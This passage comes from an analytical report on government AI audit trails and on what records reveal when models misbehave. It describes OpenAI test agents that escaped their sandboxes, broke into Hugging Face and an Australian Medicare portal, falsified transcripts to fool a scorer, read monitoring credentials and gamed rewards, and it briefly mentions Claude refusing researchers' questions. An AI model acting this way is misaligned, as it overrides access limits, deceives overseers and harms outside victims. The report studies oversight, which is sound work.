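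Now suppose the log vanished in the week after an inquiry opened. If 20% of the deliberate gaps and 1% of the innocent ones appear in that week, the chance that this gap was deliberate rises to about 88%. But if automatic deletion is common and 10% of the innocent gaps also appear then, the chance is only about 43%, because honest operators would lose logs at that time more often.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

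A shortage of money or staff is the most ordinary reason for a missing audit trail. FedScoop reported that CSOSA, which supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., named funding and staffing as "pressures" on its work in general, including AI. The Federation of American Scientists expects smaller or poorer US agencies to struggle with safeguards that richer ones can build.

Old software can make a record impossible to produce. In October 2026 the British government said its financial systems did not allow it to publish yearly figures on its digital spending, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). In the same response it chose not to name the departments that lacked basic data hygiene, which may be defensible because such a list could help attackers.

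Haste has a similar effect. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that auditors in New South Wales, Australia, reviewed 15 government AI projects and found two that had never gone through the state's assessment framework, because the agencies introduced them before it existed. Agencies may also not know that they are using AI, in which case they can hardly plan to log it. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* describes a late 2024 audit that warned suppliers may build AI into products in ways the FBI cannot verify.

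Privacy law pushes operators to delete personal data they no longer need, and the log of an AI agent used by police contains a lot of it, including the movements of people who are never charged. Secrecy can also protect lives, because a corrupt officer who can see who has searched for a name may work out that the person named is an informer. But these are reasons to restrict access to a log or keep it for less time, and they rarely justify keeping no log. A police force could store the sensitive entries where only a judge can open them.

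An operator could at least label the gaps in its logs. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) studied three yearly releases of the American government's public list of its AI systems and sorted the answers into six kinds: a substantive answer, an explicit no, not applicable, blank, unknown and withheld. They recommend that public files distinguish between the kinds of missing answer. An overseer can check the claim that a log entry was "withheld to protect a source", but a blank doesn't show why the information is missing.

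Blank fields in an agency's records may be harmless, even if they look suspicious. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the US Marshals Service left every risk-management field empty for a planned face-matching tool. The safeguards were required only for systems already in use.

### Signs of intent

Deletion after an inquiry begins is probably the strongest sign of deliberate avoidance, because the official knows that someone wants the record. The main innocent explanation is automatic deletion. If a police force's system deletes logs after six months and an inquiry opens in the fifth, the evidence can disappear without anyone choosing to delete it. An investigator should find out when someone set the deletion rule and whether the force suspended it after learning of the inquiry. Letting the deletion go ahead after receiving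 a written order to preserve the log would be either deliberate or seriously negligent.

If logging worked and then stopped, lack of skill is no longer a good explanation, but a fault, an upgrade or storage costs could still be the reason. The evidence of deliberate avoidance is much stronger if only one log stopped, shortly before the disputed activity, and nobody documented the change. Berulis's account of a disabled monitor at the US labour board comes close to this pattern, but the agency denies that there was a breach.

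Exempting named people from logging is also fairly strong evidence of deliberate avoidance. A tight budget affects everyone on a system, so it cannot explain why the log leaves out only a minister's two aides. Undercover work or fear of a spy in the IT department might explain it, but an honest operator would still record the aides' activity somewhere an independent person could inspect. An exemption for a role, such as restoring backups, is weaker evidence because it may have a technical cause.

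If a system kept thorough records of subordinates but none of their leaders, that would fit the prediction of selective logging. On its own, though, this is the weakest of the five signs, because ministers rarely search police databases themselves, and an honest minister who gives an order by telephone leaves no entry either. The gap would be stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance if the leaders had accounts and used them, or if someone had removed a field that showed who ordered each search.

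An operator can't cite its budget as the reason for refusing a free fix, but most fixes have other drawbacks. A police force can make Draft One keep its first drafts by changing a setting, but it then has more material to disclose and, as California's police lobby argued, more liability. A refusal is the strongest evidence of deliberate avoidance when the operator keeps raising new objections after the supplier has resolved the earlier ones.

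Several signs of deliberate avoidance are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. A botched upgrade, for example, could switch off a log and erase its old entries on the same day. Even good evidence that someone avoided logging on purpose does not show what they were hiding, which may be the stalking of a girlfriend, a bribe, a political order or a warning to a journalist.

### Six systems under different regimes

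*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) is the widest comparison of government AI systems on this subject. It traces six systems from six countries through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. It uses public sources, including journalism, technical audits, procurement notices, official statements and leaked screenshots.

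| System | Country and use | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States, number-plate cameras | Officers must log a purpose but often use vague words |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom, police | Operators have wide discretion, and procedures vary between deployments |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Tests found bias against non-Dutch applicants; the city dropped the system |
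| Lavender | Israel, choice of military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP | China, policing in Xinjiang | Arbitrary criteria led to detention; little is public about its safeguards |
| Sfera | Russia, face payment in the Moscow metro | Police reportedly used it to detain protesters and are exempt from the biometric data law |

Sania and colleagues expected the features that help authoritarian practices to vary significantly with regime type, but they found no clear pattern. Both democracies and autocracies had gaps in their rules and users who ignored safeguards. Centralised systems often escaped oversight because the executive or the security services ran them. With Flock, responsibility was spread across the company, the police and private camera owners, so nobody was clearly accountable for misuse.

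The same results favour democracies in one respect. Third parties evaluated SlimmeCheck and the British vans, and SlimmeCheck is the only system that officials formally dismantled after audits. Weak safeguards may be common everywhere, but when a government gives outsiders access, they seem more likely to find the weaknesses, and officials seem more likely to act on them.

Six cases are also far too few to establish that regime type makes no difference. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later work, so they could easily have missed a good audit trail. They did most of the research in July and August 2025.

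The biggest limit is that the most secretive systems have the least evidence available to study. Sania and colleagues selected only systems with enough public information in English, which excludes any system a government has managed to hide. Even among the six they chose, they found less about oversight and safeguards for Lavender, IJOP and Sfera than for the others, although investigators have uncovered more about IJOP's technical design than about Flock's. The study also documents weak safeguards without establishing why anyone left them weak, so it can't distinguish intent from neglect.

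### What American agencies failed to document

If rich democracies that are legally required to document their AI still fail to do so, a similar failure elsewhere is poor evidence of a cover-up. The American inventories provide a rough test of whether agencies keep such records. They list AI systems and their safeguards but do not log individual uses. Still, an agency that cannot list its systems is unlikely to have good audit trails for all of them.

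GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the early AI inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI, which suggests confusion rather than concealment.

For 2024, agencies had to flag AI that affected people's rights or safety and adopt certain safeguards by 1 December, or stop using it. The White House budget office (OMB)'s *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, including 227 that agencies flagged. Of those 227, 206 received extensions of up to a year, according to the inventory's official companion page, the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

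Vota (2026), in *USA*, calls this a "91% non-compliance rate". The arithmetic is right, but the phrase suggests that these systems had no safeguards, when an agency could need an extension because of one missing item. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, wrote as the federal chief information officer that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. But she understated how common the extensions were when she described them as granted in "select cases".

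OMB considered the agency's reasons, its plans to reduce the risk in the meantime, and the damage to public services if the AI had to go offline. This looks much more like slow administration than an effort to hide repression. But the inventory left out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it provides no evidence about the parts of government with the most to hide.

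The Trump administration replaced the rights and safety labels with a single "high-impact" category and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when it asked 28 agencies about their compliance:

- The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- Veterans Affairs completed nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed uses, which included tools for reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them.
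- NASA claimed that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from some systems, which exempted those systems from the requirements.
- Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce and Transportation neither answered nor posted updates.

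Relabelling a system near a deadline resembles the "exempt days" that let Indian nurses miss work, but it may still be honest. The Energy Department's two relabelled systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that may never have belonged in the high-impact category. Across the government, Das and colleagues found that 44 of 272 uses flagged in a later, larger version of the 2024 inventory fell outside that category in 2025. Most of the entries contained either no reason or a template sentence. Giving a specific reason for each change would have taken little effort and made the honest cases easy to recognise.

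The silence of Justice and Homeland Security is harder to interpret. Both departments have reasons to avoid scrutiny. Homeland Security agents use an app that matches people's faces against a database, and an outside analysis cited by Biometric Update found before the deadline that none of the FBI's nine deployed high-impact AI uses had completed the required steps. But Homeland Security had also been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, and Commerce and Transportation, which have less obvious reasons to hide anything, were also silent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse because agencies had known the deadline was coming.

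### No central count in Britain

The British government does not have a complete list either. In February 2026, the technology minister Ian Murray was asked how many AI tools central government was using, and he answered that no single compulsory mechanism counts them all, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A transparency standard requires departments to publish a record of certain tools, but the standard is government policy, not law. A team must commit to publishing the record before it can get money for such a tool, so a tool that needs no new money could presumably go unrecorded.

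The standard covers tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about them, with exemptions for matters such as national security (Business News Wales, *New Records Detail How AI Helps Government Make Quick, Accurate Decisions*). When an MP asked in 2025 which language models the public sector used, the minister responsible referred to the records published under the standard (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). These records are useful for the tools they cover, but they do not show how many other tools exist.

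Murray openly admitted the gap and said work was under way to improve reporting, which fits neglect better than concealment. But repressive governments can't always claim the same lack of capacity. The Chinese authorities combined medical, location, utility and communications data on the Uyghurs in IJOP. A state that can do this can also record which officer searched the data. It may well do so, but outsiders know little about the system's logs.

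### Stated motives and inferred ones

Direct evidence of motive is scarce. The clearest example is the Axon manager's remark about "disclosure headaches". The advice to keep Flock searches vague is weaker evidence because it is known from press reports, as is the alleged order about DOGE's accounts because it is known second-hand. All three examples come from the United States, and none shows a government hiding repression.

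The claim that repressive governments deliberately avoid logging their AI use rests on inference. The convictions based on old police archives, the formal models and the gap in Russian law all lend it some support, but no public document appears to show a repressive government ordering that its AI use go unlogged to escape punishment. It is well established that some officials avoid records to escape scrutiny. It is plausible but unproven that repressive governments do this systematically with AI, and proof may come only if a regime falls and someone opens its files.

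Outsiders can get evidence about whether neglect explains missing logs by offering a ministry free storage and a technician to set up the logs. A ministry that lacks money or skill has good reason to accept. If it refuses both without giving a reason, neglect becomes a much less likely explanation.

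## What is lost when an unlogged model misbehaves

A ministry may lack an audit trail because it is hiding something or because it ran out of storage. Either way, when its AI model misbehaves, the people who have to deal with it are missing the same evidence. Without that evidence, they have to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to the model, find out how far it went, stop it, and learn why it happened.

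| Step | Record it uses | What an operator without that record can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Logs and alerts that somebody reads | Wait for a breakdown, a large bill or a complaint |
| Attributing | Entries that link an action to a model, an account and a prompt | Question the staff and guess from the timing |
| Finding the extent | Every tool call and every system the model reached | Inspect machines one at a time for damage |
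| Stopping | A list of running copies, accounts and credentials | Switch everything off |
| Learning | Prompts, written reasoning and training history | Replace the model without knowing whether the next one has the same fault |

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much these records matter. In both, models that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI both supplied and operated the models, and it kept detailed records. Neither incident involved a repressive state or a government-run model, so extending their lessons to unlogged government systems is an inference.

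### Two companies investigating one break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in a service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

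Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when the language models it uses to sort through its security data flagged it, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model had carried them out. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one without safeguards.

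Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* later put the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That count starts two days before OpenAI's dates for the break-in, apparently because it includes the agents' takeover of an outside server they used as a base. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs and from agent logs investigators recovered from that server, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*.

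On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had realized that its own agents had carried out the attack. Two days later OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual requests inside its research network, where agents were still breaking into systems. Staff traced the requests to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service.

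OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced in its response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

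Attribution therefore required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept none, Hugging Face would still have known the server's name and could have asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI could have confirmed that it owned the server, but it would have struggled to determine whether an employee, an intruder or a model had used it.

### What the transcripts added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from much fuller records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra are at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and relied mainly on two sets of records. These were a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised inside the package service, and about 1,300 transcripts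 of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Hugging Face's logs showed an automated attacker using many short-lived machines, but they could not show that the attacker was hundreds of agents from separate test runs, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

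The prompts showed that no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In a police force or a ministry, whether someone had ordered the attack would be the most important question. OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target and warned that any other method would count as a failure. The agents did give one another assignments on the message board, however, and may have treated these as instructions. An investigator who had only Hugging Face's logs could reasonably have suspected an OpenAI employee.

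The agents' purpose is less certain. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets, which suggests that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

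Even with records this good, two teams could still disagree about the motive. But the evidence for the second explanation was in the transcripts, and without them theft of answers would probably have remained the accepted explanation.

Coverage also differed greatly. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The security firm behind the SC Media article had no access to either company's logs and worked from files the agents had left in two public repositories. It could reconstruct some individual commands, but only a small part of the attack. The files' upload times spanned less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108.

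The investigation at OpenAI had weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the data. The researchers could request more, but they could not search its systems themselves. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Stopping the agents and finding the cause

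Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers without knowing where they came from. But the models kept running at OpenAI, where agents were still gaining control of internal systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

To stop the models, OpenAI's staff had to know what to look for. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down all work on the unreleased model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI overlooked this version despite having so much information, so a ministry without a list of its running models would probably overlook more.

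Such a ministry could cut the power to the whole data centre, which would stop any model running there, along with everything else the centre does. It would not close accounts that the model had opened elsewhere, and any hidden accounts on the ministry's own machines could still be there when the power came back.

To find the cause, OpenAI reviewed written reasoning and actions from millions of earlier runs, going back months before the attack. In one training run that contributed to the unreleased model, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to give a post on a test website a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

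Without this history, OpenAI might have blamed the flaw in the package service and investigated no further. It had already tried to repair that service on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier break-in, by blocking the vulnerable route and removing a shared credential. Within days the agents had found other ways to reach the internet and exchange messages.

### Records within the model's reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. The agents' reasoning suggested that the aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than human investigators, and the cases the researchers found were obvious tests. But they could not rule out subtler falsification they had missed. OpenAI maintains that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, so the two accounts appear to differ on whether false entries reached those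 logs.

The agents also reached some of the systems meant to monitor them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

An audit trail therefore has to be kept on a system where the model can't change old entries or control how new ones are written. A second, independent record helps catch entries that were false from the start, which the chain of fingerprints described earlier does not. Wijk and colleagues could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, and so check one source against the other.

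This is a problem for a secretive ministry, because the fewer people it wants to see the log, the more likely it is to keep the only copy on the same closed network as the model.

### The Medicare portal

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident found another one. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the model gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

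Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to establish who knew what and when. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | Who learned of it | From what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody | The run was in OpenAI's records, but nobody had examined it |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of old training and test runs |
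| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal | An email that OpenAI had sent the day before |
| 15 September | More of the agency's executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | The agency's own tests, which confirmed the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office | A minister's staff |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident, although it had the evidence the whole time. It then waited another 29 days before telling the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they first saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The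 agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September.

OpenAI could have warned the agency in August that its findings were incomplete and corrected them later. The agency could then have closed the hole about a month earlier. Investigating first does have some merit, because early findings can be wrong. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September contained the same assurance, but the statement ten days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

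The agency searched its own logs to check whether the model had done only what OpenAI described. Those logs had not alerted anyone in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The incident eventually came to light because OpenAI had kept records. If the company had deleted them after 30 days, the August review would have found nothing.

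### OpenAI had records and still missed the warnings

One could read the OpenAI case as evidence that logs do little good. On 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it, made repairs, and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant.

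OpenAI concedes that it could have reacted sooner, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. If the staff on call had stopped the tests on 27 June and someone had found out why the agents were talking to one another, the attack two weeks later might not have happened. Logs are useless if nobody reads them or if the people who read them can't stop anything.

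But the same records later let OpenAI work out what it had missed. Without them, it might never have found the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves every day, and each day there is a fixed chance p that someone finds out. The average time to discovery is then 1/p days. To use made-up numbers, p might be 20% if the operator keeps logs and reads them, so discovery would take five days on average. If the operator has no logs and depends on breakdowns and complaints, p might be 1%, and the average would be a hundred days. After 30 days, the chance that nobody has noticed is about 0.1% with the logs and 74% without them.

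Logs help less when an operator reads them carelessly, but they still help. An operator that missed most of its alerts and had only a 5% chance each day of detecting the misbehavior would need 20 days on average, a fifth of the time an operator without logs would need.

Logs are less helpful against fast attacks. The agents at Hugging Face took under 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator control in several parts of its network. With a 20% daily chance of discovery, the chance of catching them within that time is about 11%. To interrupt such an attack, an operator needs automatic alerts and people with the authority to act on them at night.

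The example also understates the disadvantage of having no logs, because in it the misbehaviour continues until someone notices. The Medicare agent was active only between about four and five in the morning on a single day, so after that no one could catch it in the act. An operator can still discover such an incident months later from stored records, but without them must rely on the victim having noticed.

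### A model, an official or a foreign spy

In a secretive state, three very different events can also leave the same traces. Suppose a telephone company tells the interior ministry that someone used the organised-crime unit's credential at two in the morning to download the phone locations of several cabinet members. The police AI agent may have fetched them without being asked, as in the fictional log entry earlier. An officer may have downloaded them to sell. Or a foreign intelligence service may have stolen the credential.

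The ministry should suspend the agent if it acted on its own, arrest the officer if one instructed it, and search its network if an intruder did. If it arrests an innocent officer, the agent carries on. With an audit trail, the ministry could normally tell these cases apart. Selective logging could make matters worse. If the agent was working for a senior official whose account is left out of the log, the ministry would find no entry and might well conclude that the request had come from outside.

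Hugging Face's first account of the attack shows how easily even a well-run organisation can mistake a model's own act for a hostile one. Both of its explanations involved someone using a model as a weapon, which was a sensible guess but wrong. A government that already believes it has enemies everywhere would probably make the same guess, and might retaliate against a foreign state that had done nothing.

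OpenAI and Hugging Face cleared up the confusion because their staff could tell each other what they had found. In a repressive state, a technician who finds that a model opened files it should not have touched is safest saying nothing. If he reports it, he may have to explain why the model was working near those files and on whose orders. If the original order was illegal, his report exposes the person who gave it. If he blames the model, his superiors may suspect him of hiding his own search of the files, and if he blames foreign spies, someone has to answer for letting them in.

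Bad news reaches leaders slowly even where nobody risks prison. In Australia, news of the incident took nine days to reach the prime minister's office after OpenAI's email. Security staff at first rated the incident as low impact, and officials spent some of that time worrying that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready.

### Victims abroad and states with little expertise

An agent with internet access can do harm in a country that has no say over it. OpenAI's review found activity affecting the websites of four Australian public bodies, including a crime statistics office and a state health department. The seriousness varied, and one of the four was not compromised. These agents had been looking up statistics. An agent working for a foreign army or police force might do more damage, because its operator could have given it powerful tools and confidential data.

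The victim's own logs are then the main evidence. They may be enough to notice the intrusion and repair the damage, as at Hugging Face, but the victim can't switch off a model that runs in another country. It has to ask the operator, who, without records, may not know whether its model was responsible, or want to find out. In the earlier inequality, the ruler counts only harm he would bear himself, so harm to foreigners gives him little reason to keep a trail unless they can trace it to him.

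A state with few technical staff would find it harder to notice such misbehaviour. OpenAI had a security monitoring tool, responders on call, outside specialists and researchers who could search millions of runs, and it still noticed the problem late. The METR and Redwood investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Services Australia, a rich country's agency with a 24-hour security centre, missed the intrusion into its portal altogether. A poorer government can download a strong open-weight model without gaining any of that expertise. If it also has weak auditors and no free press, it has few ways to find out about misbehaviour except the log.

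AI analysis of logs may help ministries with small staffs investigate incidents. When commercial models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A small ministry could do the same or send its logs to foreign experts, but only if it had kept them.

The evidence on these two incidents does not document an unlogged government model escaping control. Such a case might be hard to recognise from outside, since a foreign victim could see much the same thing Hugging Face saw on 16 July, a break-in by an AI system of unknown origin. In July 2026 the operator had records to compare with the victim's, and identifying the source took four days.

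## What the supplier of the model can see and demand

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI both made and ran the models, so its staff could search the records. When a ministry uses a supplier's model, what the supplier can see depends mainly on whose computers the model runs on.

| Form of supply | What the supplier sees by default | What a contract can add | What the supplier can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
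| Model on the supplier's servers | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and their results, the customer's account | Named users, stated purposes, a longer retention period | One account or the whole customer |
| Supplier's model on the government's own or classified network | Almost nothing after delivery | Security-cleared staff, safety filters run by the supplier, inspection of logs | Only the parts it still runs; it can also withhold the next model |
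| Open-weight model | Nothing | Licence terms that the supplier can't check | Nothing |

A supplier that hosts a model receives every prompt the model answers. If the police agent in the earlier example ran on the supplier's servers, the prompt, the phone-location call that nobody had asked for and the 60 days of locations would all pass through the supplier's computers. The supplier would probably know which police force's account was being used but not which detective was typing, and it could not tell whether he had a case file on the driver. Some customers also negotiate contracts under which the supplier stores no prompts.

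Hosting a model has let its supplier detect misuse that appears to involve a repressive state. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs by comparing transport bookings with police records. OpenAI could ban the account, but it couldn't stop the project from continuing with another model.

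### What Anthropic could see on classified networks

The best evidence about classified networks comes from a US lawsuit. Anthropic has supplied its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) compares Claude Gov with the commercial version. Anthropic's safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

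Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model it has delivered. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. These facts come largely from an Anthropic executive, and the company had an interest in appearing harmless, but the government did not rebut them. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

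Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it could not detect a breach of either ban. If an official had used Claude Gov to profile protesters across the country, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a leak, a lawsuit or the press. It could not detect misbehaviour by the model either. The risk scores might contain a trace of it, but only the operator could check them.

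### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include the words "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

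Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons for refusing. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract limited only by the law would therefore allow much of the surveillance he feared. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

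The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to the president should decide how to use the tools they buy, within the law. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He later said Anthropic had suggested that officials could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. A commander would understandably dislike that. In an early court filing, the Pentagon also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

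Anthropic let the deadline pass. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply stop buying it, and the government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

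On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that the first law covers sabotage by an "adversary", which does not describe a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, arguing instead that the company might poison a future version.

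On 25 September the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation under the second law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent.

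The two courts also weighed the same incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the evidence the appeals court relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly claimed that a potential military operation would breach its terms. The California court noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using commercial Claude and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. It also found it undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

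For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands, and a permanent injunction from California covers the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

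The dispute was about permitted uses, but it also affects how much access suppliers will dare to request. One of Anthropic's best arguments was that it could not see or stop what the government did with its model. If it had demanded a copy of the logs, or the power to suspend a unit that broke the rules, the government could much more easily have portrayed it as a threat. Yet the argument failed in Washington. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. A cautious supplier will probably conclude that asking for more access can only make its position worse.

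### What OpenAI accepted

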